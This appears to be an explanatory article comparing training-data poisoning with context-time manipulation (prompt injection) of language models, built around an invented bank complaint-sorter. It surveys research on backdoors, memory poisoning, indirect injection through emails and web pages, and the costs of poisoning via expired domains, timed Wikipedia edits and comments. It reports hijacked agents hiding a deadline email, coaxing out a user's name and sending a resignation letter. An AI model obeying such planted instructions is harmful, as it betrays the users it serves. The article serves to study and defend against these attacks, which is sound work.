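# Context-time manipulation and training-data poisoning: how the two threats to language models differ

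## What the two attacks are and how they are compared

Training-data poisoning and context-time manipulation are two ways to make a large language model do what an attacker wants. In training-data poisoning, the attacker places chosen examples or documents in the data from which the model learns. In context-time manipulation, the attacker leaves the training alone and changes the trained model's input, which may be an instruction, a worked example, a document or the output of a tool. Poisoning is older, as attacks through the prompt became possible only with models that take their task from a prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case of poisoning to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

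### Weights, context and two ways to set a task

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, which are called weights and written here as θ. The weights don't change after training, so everyone who uses that model gets answers from the same θ.

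The context, meaning all the text the model receives for an answer, differs from one answer to the next. It usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the product. Worked examples may follow, then documents from a search, then the user's input.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Nobody reads that much text before training on it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller dataset chosen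 for a purpose, such as labelled examples of a single task or sample answers that show how an assistant should behave. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat each stage as a separate opening for an attacker, because each one changes θ.

In-context learning changes nothing in θ. Someone writes an instruction into the prompt, often with a few worked input-output pairs called demonstrations, and the model carries the pattern over to a new input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, write such a prompt as

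C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(x_N, y_N)}

where I is the instruction and each s(xᵢ, yᵢ) is an input and its label set out in a fixed template. The new input comes last, in the same template with the label left blank, and the model fills the blank. Take the prompt away and the model no longer does the task.

A general model has to be told which task to do and how, either through training examples or in the text of a prompt. The example from here on is an invented bank that sorts incoming complaints into urgent and routine. A member of staff sees the urgent ones the same day, and the routine ones wait. The bank can build the sorter in two ways. Version F is a model that the bank fine-tunes on 10,000 past complaints, each with a label. Version P is a general model whose weights the bank never changes. For every complaint, the bank's software assembles a prompt from a written policy on what counts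 as urgent, 16 demonstrations drawn from a store of past cases, and the complaint itself.

The two versions might agree on nearly every complaint, but the knowledge of what "urgent" means is in θ for version F and in the context for version P. The bank's role also differs. With version P, an outside company is the developer, which trains the model, and the bank is only the deployer, which builds the model into a service and runs it. With version F, the bank also does part of the developer's job.

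### What a threat model states

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin by writing down a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows, and can access.

Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker goals: making the system unusable, making it give wrong or planted outputs, extracting private information, and getting past the restrictions its owner has placed on it. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the white-box case, where they know everything about the system including its weights, to the black-box case, where they know almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The kinds of access in the taxonomy are control over training data, control over the model itself, the ability to send queries, and control over outside resources that the model will read. Training-data poisoning uses control over training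 data, while context-time manipulation mostly uses queries and outside resources. An attacker with control over the model can tamper with the training procedure or the weights and then hand over the tampered model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning. This comparison does not cover model poisoning.

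Published studies assume attackers with different amounts of knowledge and control, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will and wants the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker plants documents in the pretraining data without knowing how the developer will later train the model or what conversation format it will use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in attacking models that act through software tools, which gave contestants more advantages. Each contestant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, read the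 whole conversation before writing the attack, knew the exact action to bring about, and could see which tools the model had used. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers seldom have this much knowledge and control, and that the competition's success rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Training-data poisoning

Let D be the training data the developer means to use and P the attacker's poison. The developer trains on both together and gets different weights from the ones D alone would have produced:

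θ′ = Train(D ∪ P)

Every later answer is then y = f(θ′, c, x), where c is text from the developer or deployer and x is the input. Both c and x may be clean. Because every answer depends on θ′, the poison can affect any of them, though most attackers target a small part of the model's behaviour.

Some poisoned data affects how the model handles ordinary inputs, with no special signal needed. It may worsen the model's performance in general, or change its answers on only one kind of input. Suppose an attacker wants the bank to ignore complaints about disputed card payments. The attacker gets a batch of these complaints into the 10,000, all labelled "routine" however serious the loss they describe. After the bank fine-tunes, version F sends every customer's complaints about disputed card payments to the back of the queue, and the attacker doesn't need to do anything more.

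This version of the attack, called label flipping, requires the attacker to be able to set or change labels. If the bank's own staff label the complaints and the attacker can only submit them, the attacker has to use clean-label poisoning, which is harder to make work. In that attack, the examples are labelled correctly, but the model still learns something false from them.

A backdoor is behaviour that the poison plants in the weights and that appears only in the presence of a trigger. Fendley and colleagues write the trigger as a function T that alters an input. If y* is the answer the attacker wants, a successful backdoor gives

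f(θ′, c, T(x)) = y*, while f(θ′, c, x) ≈ f(θ, c, x)

In the bank's case, the attacker's examples would be complaints of every sort, all labelled "routine" and all containing the same odd phrase. Version F would sort complaints correctly unless they contained that phrase. Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers where T changes a sentence's syntax instead of inserting a fixed string. Poisoning without a trigger is the special case T(x) = x, which they call the identity trigger.

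The line between the two kinds is less sharp than the formula suggests, because "is about a disputed card payment" is also a condition on the input and could be called a trigger. It makes sense to draw the line by what ordinary inputs contain. Honest customers write about card payments every day but don't write the odd phrase, so somebody has to supply it. This is why Vassilev and colleagues, in their treatment of classifiers, describe backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. The exception is a trigger that occurs without anyone supplying it, such as a date.

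### Context-time manipulation

Here the weights are the same before and after the attack:

y = f(θ, c + δ, x)

δ is the attacker's contribution. The plus sign is used loosely, since an attacker may insert, replace or delete words. δ may also arrive inside the input, in which case x stands for what an honest sender would have written. The formula describes a single answer, and the attack affects the next one only if δ is in the context again.

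The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets a visitor type text into a website's form and have the database run part of it as a command. A model likewise receives the bank's policy and a stranger's letter as one run of tokens, and nothing in the format guarantees that it will treat the policy as an instruction and the letter as data.

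In direct injection, the attacker is the user. If the bank put version P behind a chat window on its website, a customer could complain about a lost bank card and add an instruction meant to override the policy and have the case marked urgent. Such an attack is usually called a jailbreak when it aims to get past restrictions on what the model may produce.

In indirect injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. This is the form that threatens version P as the bank runs it. The sorter has no chat window. Staff operate it, and complaints come in by email, so a sender can include a line addressed to the software instead of to the staff. The same person could write the same words in a direct injection, but this one is indirect because the model is working for the bank. One scenario in Dziemian and colleagues' competition is similar.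 A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a marketing email in the inbox contains a hidden instruction. In the successful attack, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary, and presents the rest as though nothing had happened.

An attack through altered demonstrations needs no instruction. The attacker changes the worked examples, and the model picks up the wrong pattern from them. Wang and colleagues tested this by making small edits to the words and characters of the examples, with a limit on how far each could drift from the original. They left the labels and the new input unchanged. On a standard test of sorting short texts by subject, LLaMA-7B with eight altered demonstrations misclassified 97.72% of the inputs it had classified correctly with clean ones. The models tested were small and dated from 2023 or earlier,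 so this figure is out of date. The result on reused demonstrations matters more here, because a deployer puts the same demonstrations in front of many inputs. Wang and colleagues tuned one set of altered examples on a sample of inputs, and it still succeeded on up to 72.32% of inputs not used in the tuning.

An attacker who can write to the bank's store of past cases can affect complaints that he will never see. He replaces a few entries so that reports of missing money appear as routine. Whenever the software draws those entries among its 16, the context contains δ again. Each use changes only one answer, as in the formula, but the store can supply the same δ for months.

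Both attacks can affect both versions of the sorter. Version P's weights were trained on data that someone may have poisoned, and version F reads each complaint before sorting it, so the text of a complaint could manipulate the model.

### How the literature uses the same words

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" in several senses, and the inconsistency has since spread. *TRIS* (2026) covers what its title calls knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the collection that a model searches before it answers. This changes no weights, so it counts here as context-time manipulation. *MemoryGraft* (2025) has a formula, M′ = M ∪ M_poison, that looks just like the one for training-data poisoning, but M is a store of an assistant's past experience. Such memory poisoning does not change θ, but it can still last. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction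 stored in the first session was still being added to the context before the twentieth. The meaning of "backdoor" has shifted too. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an earlier attack that puts "backdoor triggers" into demonstrations and queries with no fine-tuning. Whatever a paper's title, an attack that leaves θ unchanged belongs with context-time manipulation.

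### Five questions

The two attacks can be compared on five questions, here put to the bank.

- What access does the attacker need? One attacker must reach the 10,000 labelled complaints or the text behind the general model, and the other must reach something that the sorter reads while it works.
- How large a budget does the attack take? For poisoning the budget is an amount of material, counted in documents, tokens or a share of the data. For context-time manipulation it is more often a number of attempts, and an attack success rate (the share of attempts that give the attacker what he wanted) depends on what its authors count as one. Wang and colleagues count each test input once, however many edits they tried on it, while Dziemian and colleagues count every interaction in which a contestant tried an attack.
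- How long does the attack last, and what does the bank have to do to be rid of it?
- How could the bank detect it, and would it have to look in the data, in the finished model or in the day's incoming mail?
- Who is responsible for preventing the attack, and who answers for the harm when an urgent complaint has sat for weeks in the wrong queue: the developer, the bank, or whoever supplied the data?

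## Three views on which attack matters more

Few researchers say outright that one of the two attacks is worse. Most study one of them and explain why it is serious. Their work provides premises for three positions: that training-data poisoning is graver, that context-time manipulation is graver, and that the difference between the two is shrinking. The premises are theirs, but the rankings are inferences, except where an author compares the two attacks directly.

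"Graver" can also mean two things, as a rough formula shows:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm done by each success

The harm from each successful attack depends on how many people it reaches and how long it continues before somebody stops it. People who worry most about poisoning are thinking of this harm, while those who worry most about context-time manipulation are usually thinking of how many attacks are attempted and what share succeed.

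### The case that poisoning is graver

The argument has four premises:

1. An outsider can get text into the data on which a developer pretrains a general model.
2. Every user of the model gets answers from the same weights, so one successful act can reach all of them.
3. Tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal a backdoor.
4. The developer's later training does not reliably remove the backdoor, so repair may mean training again without the poison.

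A context-time attack changes only the answers a model gives with the manipulated text in its context. If the premises hold, a successful poisoning does more harm than a successful context-time attack and is therefore more serious.

According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack "needs no privileged access", only documents that end up in a large crawl of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, study how those documents might get there. They say earlier studies mostly exploited established sources such as Wikipedia, which don't represent the scale and variety of a real pretraining set, and ignored the selection that developers do after the crawl. They instead use public discussion interfaces, which let outsiders add text to other people's web pages. Because posted text may not end up in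 a model's training data, they also built an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate whether it survives crawling and selection. They conclude, cautiously, that such text is "a possible vector".

The premise about reach follows from the way developers serve their models. Poisoning the general model behind the bank's version P exposes the customers of every business that uses the model, including the bank's, while poisoning the 10,000 complaints behind version F exposes only the bank's customers. The premise is therefore much stronger for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Even in pretraining, wide reach does not guarantee harm, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, though having more users makes that more likely. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses a similar argument to justify its main measure, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 runs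 produces the planted command, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users and the attacker needs only one success.

There is good evidence that tests on clean inputs miss backdoors. Souly and colleagues note that the usual evaluations can fail to detect them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. It concludes that a capability test on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present". Graf and colleagues also call the harmful behaviours "difficult to detect and mitigate". Other kinds of inspection may still work, but developers can't use ordinary benchmarks to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

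The argument is weakest on repair. Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean data, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings, but they did not test whether theirs would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this, and its backdoors outlasted several stages of clean training, which gives the premise some support. But neither paper claims that a developer has to start from scratch, so "repair may mean retraining" goes a step beyond their findings.

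Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning "attacks do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier." They reason that a larger training set gives an attacker more places to put poison, while the number of poisoned documents needed (about 250 in their main experiments) hardly changes. Success rates in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also rose with model size, and the paper predicts that the largest commercial models will be at least as vulnerable. However, the largest model in that paper had 4 billion weights, the largest that Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion, and nobody has published the same experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model.

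Souly and colleagues themselves raise a point on the other side in their statement on the ethics of publishing. The attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, adapting the search to what turns up. In a context-time attack, the developer releases the model first, and attackers then experiment on it for as long as it stays in service. A poisoning attacker can still make some changes later, since the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes the agent fetch a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time. But an attacker whose documents failed to plant the backdoor has to wait for another training run.

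### The case that context-time manipulation is graver

Here the premises are about opportunity:

1. Anyone who can write text that the model will read can try an attack.
2. An attempt is cheap, takes effect at once, and can be followed by another if it fails.
3. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and nobody has a complete fix.
4. Models increasingly act on what they read, so a success may send an email or move money as well as spoil an answer.

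Successful context-time attacks will therefore be far more common than successful poisonings and will do more total harm, even if each one reaches fewer people.

In the bank example, context-time manipulation takes less effort than poisoning. A customer who wants to jump version P's queue needs only an email account. If his first complaint is classed as routine, he can word the next one differently and send it the same afternoon. To poison version F for the same result, he would have to get a batch of complaints with the labels he needs into the next training set, then wait for the bank to train on it.

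Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of this view in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They are also among the few to compare the two attacks directly. They write that, compared with backdoor attacks on language models, prompt injection takes "less technical skills, ML capabilities, cost to run the attack", and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. They expect this to give attackers an economic reason to prefer prompt injection, but they do not say that it causes greater harm.

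Greshake and colleagues tested mock applications with tools for search, email and memory, as well as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. In one test they hid instructions in a web page that the user had open beside the chat. When the user asked about the weather, Bing Chat answered, asked about his plans and his job, and eventually offered him a link that encoded his name and could have sent it to the attacker. The hidden text stated only the goal, and the model came up with the small talk itself. They also found that Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in a page even when its filters would have blocked the same instructions in the chat window. Their explanation was that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled".

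Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but reported no success rates. They edited web pages on their own machine instead of waiting for Bing to find them, and their attacks on a code-completion tool were considerably less effective inside larger programs. Their work showed in 2023 that the attack was possible, but it doesn't establish how often the attack works on a current product.

### Why some institutions expect no complete fix

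The premise about instructions and data has since gained support from people who defend computer systems. In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C. He thinks the comparison with SQL injection, which the US taxonomy of attacks also draws, is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper remedy. Programmers can use parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, so he considers it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

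David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fix this one, so they should limit what the model can do, for instance by cutting its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for a language model. The "worse" in his title means worse than SQL injection, and he doesn't rank prompt injection against poisoning.

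Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar position about its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) says that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The agent may encounter hostile text across an "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and web pages. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts call such risks "a feature not a bug". OpenAI similarly says that the agents' generality makes them useful but also broadens the risks.

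To find attacks before outsiders did, OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections, try them in a simulator, study how the browser agent responded, and revise them. Unlike criminals, the attacking model could see the agent's private reasoning. One of its attacks was an email that sat in a user's inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind and released it. The company expects this cycle to "materially reduce real-world risk" over time. Its admission is worth taking seriously because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in something it sells, although the same post also advertises the defence.

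### What the OWASP ranking adds

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main risks in software, is the closest thing to an institution that ranks the two attacks. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row in its August 2026 list for applications built on language models, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists data and model poisoning fifth.

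Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for the other 25%, the first time that incidents had counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

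That could well be true, but the incident count can't confirm it, because an overrated risk would leave the same record. Those who consider poisoning the greater threat can make the same argument, since a backdoor that passes every ordinary test would not appear in a public database either. A shortage of recorded poisonings therefore proves no more than a shortage of recorded injections.

The categories don't quite match the two attacks compared here. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as user prompts altering a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", which includes jailbreaks and even accidents. The poisoning entry includes tampering with the model itself. The voters were also ranking risks to applications, which concern deployers, whereas developers do the pretraining. The list is good evidence of what practitioners worry about when they build products, but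 weaker evidence of which attack does more harm overall.

### The reply that newer models resist

The strongest objection to this case is that models have improved a great deal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as a browser agent in 129 attack scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes this result from Anthropic's own system card, which describes the company's tests of the model. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

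The zero depends on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic got it with Auto Mode on, a setting that adds one layer to scan incoming text for hidden instructions and another to block dangerous actions. The Decoder notes that without those layers, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5, higher than the 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. But they aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose them, and attackers will look for whatever it left out.

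Still, the result weakens any argument that assumes injection usually works. It lowers the second factor in the formula, the share of attempts that succeed, at least for one company's models in its own software. It doesn't change the number of people who can try, and an attacker who writes to a million inboxes can tolerate a low success rate. The result is also consistent with what David C said. He never claimed that defenders couldn't reduce the risk, and he recommended safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep every hostile sentence away from it. OWASP's project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, are blunter: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They recommend designing the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

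### The case that the distinction is weakening

Some evidence suggests that ranking the two attacks makes less and less sense. Assistants now store what they read, so manipulation of the context can last. Attackers often have to trigger a backdoor through the context, so poisoning can need a second step when the model is in use. Operators may also train later models on logs of what earlier ones read and wrote, so that a manipulated answer ends up in the weights. If all this is right, defenders face a single problem, untrusted text moving through a system over months, and gain little by asking which attack is worse. This conclusion is also an inference, and the support for it is uneven.

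The point about storage is the best supported, and it dates back to the earliest work on indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues gave one of their mock applications a simple memory and got it to save part of an attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, which restarted the attack. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who propose a safer memory design in *PerMIT*, say that stored text can turn a single injection into "a persistent compromise". They add that if users share a memory, one compromise could spread through the whole group. A context-time attack would then have some of the reach that people who consider poisoning the greater threat attribute only to attacks on shared weights.

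The point about triggers is only half right. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a rare string, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. That attack needs both kinds of access. But the paper also tested an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own request supplies. The ordinary string worked far more often, so the more dangerous backdoor in those experiments needed nothing more from the attacker once the model was in service.

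The bank example can illustrate the premise about logs. Suppose the bank runs version P for a year, then uses its decisions as the labels for training version F. A sender who manipulated version P into marking his complaints urgent has, in effect, labelled training examples for version F. None of the papers behind the other two premises tests this step, and its importance depends on how often operators train on logs that nobody has reviewed.

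The attacks may also start in the same place. Greshake and colleagues say an attacker could leave instructions on websites and in social media posts, among other places, and Graf and colleagues study public discussion interfaces as a way into pretraining data. A comment under a news story might mislead an assistant that opens the page today and also enter the training data of a model released next year. It would rarely work well for both attacks, because an instruction for immediate use has to be written differently from a document meant to teach a lasting association.

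Even if the routes converge, the remedies differ. An operator can delete a bad entry from a memory store once somebody finds it, but can't delete a backdoor from a model's weights the same way. Jiang and colleagues propose withholding outside text from the assistant until a person or a checking model has confirmed the exact content, which protects the memory but doesn't repair poisoned weights. The defences overlap more at the point where an agent acts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, which is close to what Anthropic's action-blocking layer does against injection. This kind of check doesn't depend on identifying which attack produced the command.

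### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement is about facts, starting with who can carry out each attack. Both camps say that anyone able to post text can attack, so comparing access requires knowing how much posted text ends up in a training set and how often deployed models read text from strangers. The effort each attack takes is just as unsettled. A poisoner has to produce documents and then wait for a training run, while an injector has to put effort into every attempt, so a comparison needs the number of documents required for poisoning and the number of tries required for injection.

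How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether clean training removes it before the developer replaces the model, while an injection saved in stored notes lasts until someone cleans them. Visibility is harder to judge. Poisoning can go undetected in every ordinary test, whereas an injection has to appear in the text the model reads. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and their failures may show up in the records if the operator keeps them and someone looks. It remains unclear whether text from the context enters the weights, through training on stored notes and reused logs, often enough that a defender has to plan for both attacks at once.

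## What access each attacker needs

Only some entry points are open to anyone who can post text. Entry points also differ in what the attacker has to know, how long an attack takes to have an effect, and whether it can target one victim.

### Getting into the pretraining data

Researchers on poisoning long assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point to a vast literature that "first presumes an adversary can modify a training dataset" and then studies the consequences. They asked instead whether an outsider could get poison into a real dataset, and they gave the first practical demonstration that this was possible, finding two ways to do it.

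The first attack uses expired domains. Image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures, are too large and too legally awkward to hand out as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the user gets a different picture from the one the maintainer saw. They worked out which domains gave control of the most pictures per dollar, and found that controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied would cost less than $60 a year.

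The researchers then bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for images. Their server returned only an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such a small amount of poisoned data would work, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model to match images to captions. The model misclassified the targeted image as they intended 60% of the time. Because it was not a language model, this result is weak evidence about how language models would behave.

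The second way is to time edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but people who train models on Wikipedia download a snapshot, and a bad edit captured in the snapshot stays there after volunteers delete it from the site. The snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict, usually to within half an hour, when it will reach a given article, and make the edit just before. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They estimated from 18 months of edit records that timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for a larger share in 22 of the 35 other languages they checked. They add that limits on editing and bans on abusive IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker below these rates.

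### What has changed since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began including a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Software that checks the hashes will reject a swapped picture, but it will also reject many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, only 1.1 million still matched in 2023, mostly because site owners had resized, re-encoded or removed them. Three large datasets released after the warning have no hashes.

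Developers of language models now get most of their text from Common Crawl, an archive that saves billions of web pages a month. Because the archive keeps the text itself, buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the saved copy. Timed Wikipedia edits also reach a smaller part of the data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. (One figure counts words and the other documents, so the real drop is hard to state.)

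An attacker today is more likely to go through the comment section. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a poisoned comment on a page taken at random from Common Crawl would end up in training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. That count includes pages with no comments, and an attacker who skipped those would need roughly 6,300 by the same figures. Graf and colleagues never posted anything. They replaced real comments with their own text in pages the crawler had already saved, so no moderator could delete it and the page was certain to be in the crawl. An attacker's real chance of getting a comment into the final dataset is probably lower than their estimate.

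Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the odder kinds of poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Buying advertisements did not get poison into the training data, because the text that the crawler extracts does not include the advertisement's content.

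### Later stages of training

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers on fine-tuning by what they can access: the training examples, the weights, a shared adapter (a small file of weights that users download and merge into a model), or a company's fine-tuning service. Researchers most often assume access to the training examples. An attacker with this access could be a contractor who writes sample answers, a user who rates them or a stranger who publishes a free dataset, since each supplies training data.

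| Entry point | Who can write there | What he must know | Wait before any effect | Can he aim at one victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | Roughly what crawlers save and filters remove | A crawl, a training run and a release | Only through a subject or a trigger |
| Expired domains | Anyone who buys one | The published list of addresses | Until somebody downloads the data and trains on it | Only through a subject or a trigger |
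| Timed edits | Anyone who can edit the site | When the archive will copy the page | A snapshot, a training run and a release | Only through a subject or a trigger |
| Contractors' data | People hired to write or label examples | The labelling instructions | The next round of fine-tuning | One developer, but not one of its users |
| User feedback | Users, if the developer trains on ratings | Which answers the model tends to offer | The next round of fine-tuning | One developer, but not one of its users |
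| Fine-tuning sets | Whoever publishes the set or supplies its raw material | The task, and who assigns the labels | Until somebody trains on the set | Yes, if a known organisation uses it |
| Downloaded models | Anyone who uploads a model or an adapter | What people want such a model for | Until somebody downloads and runs it | Loosely, by type of user |

A user who gives feedback has less control than a contractor, because he can only choose between answers that the model has already produced.

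Among attackers who tamper with training, those who publish a model for others to download wait the least, because they train it themselves. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The attacker may not need poisoned data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with 8 billion weights. The model worked normally as an agent for three turns, then met a "connection refused" error and issued a command to download and run an outside script. Strictly, this is model poisoning rather than training-data poisoning, but someone who downloads a finished model can't easily tell which was used.

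### Getting into the context

Most entry points to the context have a shorter wait, and several let the attacker pick his victim.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What he must know | Wait before any effect | Can he aim at one victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user | What the system does | None | Yes, whoever runs the system |
| Emails | Anyone with the address | That an assistant reads the inbox | Until it reads the message | Yes, down to one person |
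| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | What agents come looking for | Until an agent visits | Only if he can steer that agent to the page |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | Which tools the agent uses | The next call to the tool | The tool's users |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text the collection accepts | Which searches will bring the text up | Until a matching search | Yes, one organisation |
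| Demonstration store | Staff, or whatever process adds cases | How the software picks examples | The next time it picks a poisoned one | Yes, one product |
| Installed agent instructions | Anyone who can get a file onto the machine | Where the agent looks for instructions | The next time the agent works there | Yes, if he can reach the machine |
| System prompt | The deployer, or an intruder | Where the deployer keeps it | The next answer | Yes, one product |

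Email comes closest to being an attack route open to anyone. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an agent connected to a Gmail account. Manus detected the first attempt and warned the user. After several more tries, the researchers disguised the instructions well enough that Manus ran their harmless test code before issuing a warning. The vulnerability has since been fixed. TechRadar also cites a survey in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, so a stranger who knows only someone's email address has a fair chance of reaching an agent.

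An assistant's stored notes are harder to reach, since the attacker can't open them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who doesn't know which model he is attacking and can only leave text where the assistant will read it. He has to get the assistant to save a note, control what it says, and make the assistant retrieve it in a later session. In the simplest version of the attack, he needs to know only that the assistant follows plain-language instructions. In another, he has to guess what sort of fact the assistant's own instructions tell it to save. He has much less access than the public competition gave its contestants.

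An outsider can't write to the system prompt without ordinary hacking or fraud. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) lists four ways to do it: exploit a flaw in the application, compromise a software library it depends on, intercept its traffic with the model, or publish an application with the bad prompt already inside. The attacker gains more this way, because the system prompt affects every later answer and may also contain the demonstrations. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker gives cheerful sentences low scores in a prompt for rating emotion, and the model then gives lower scores to similar sentences from real users.

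### The record of real injections

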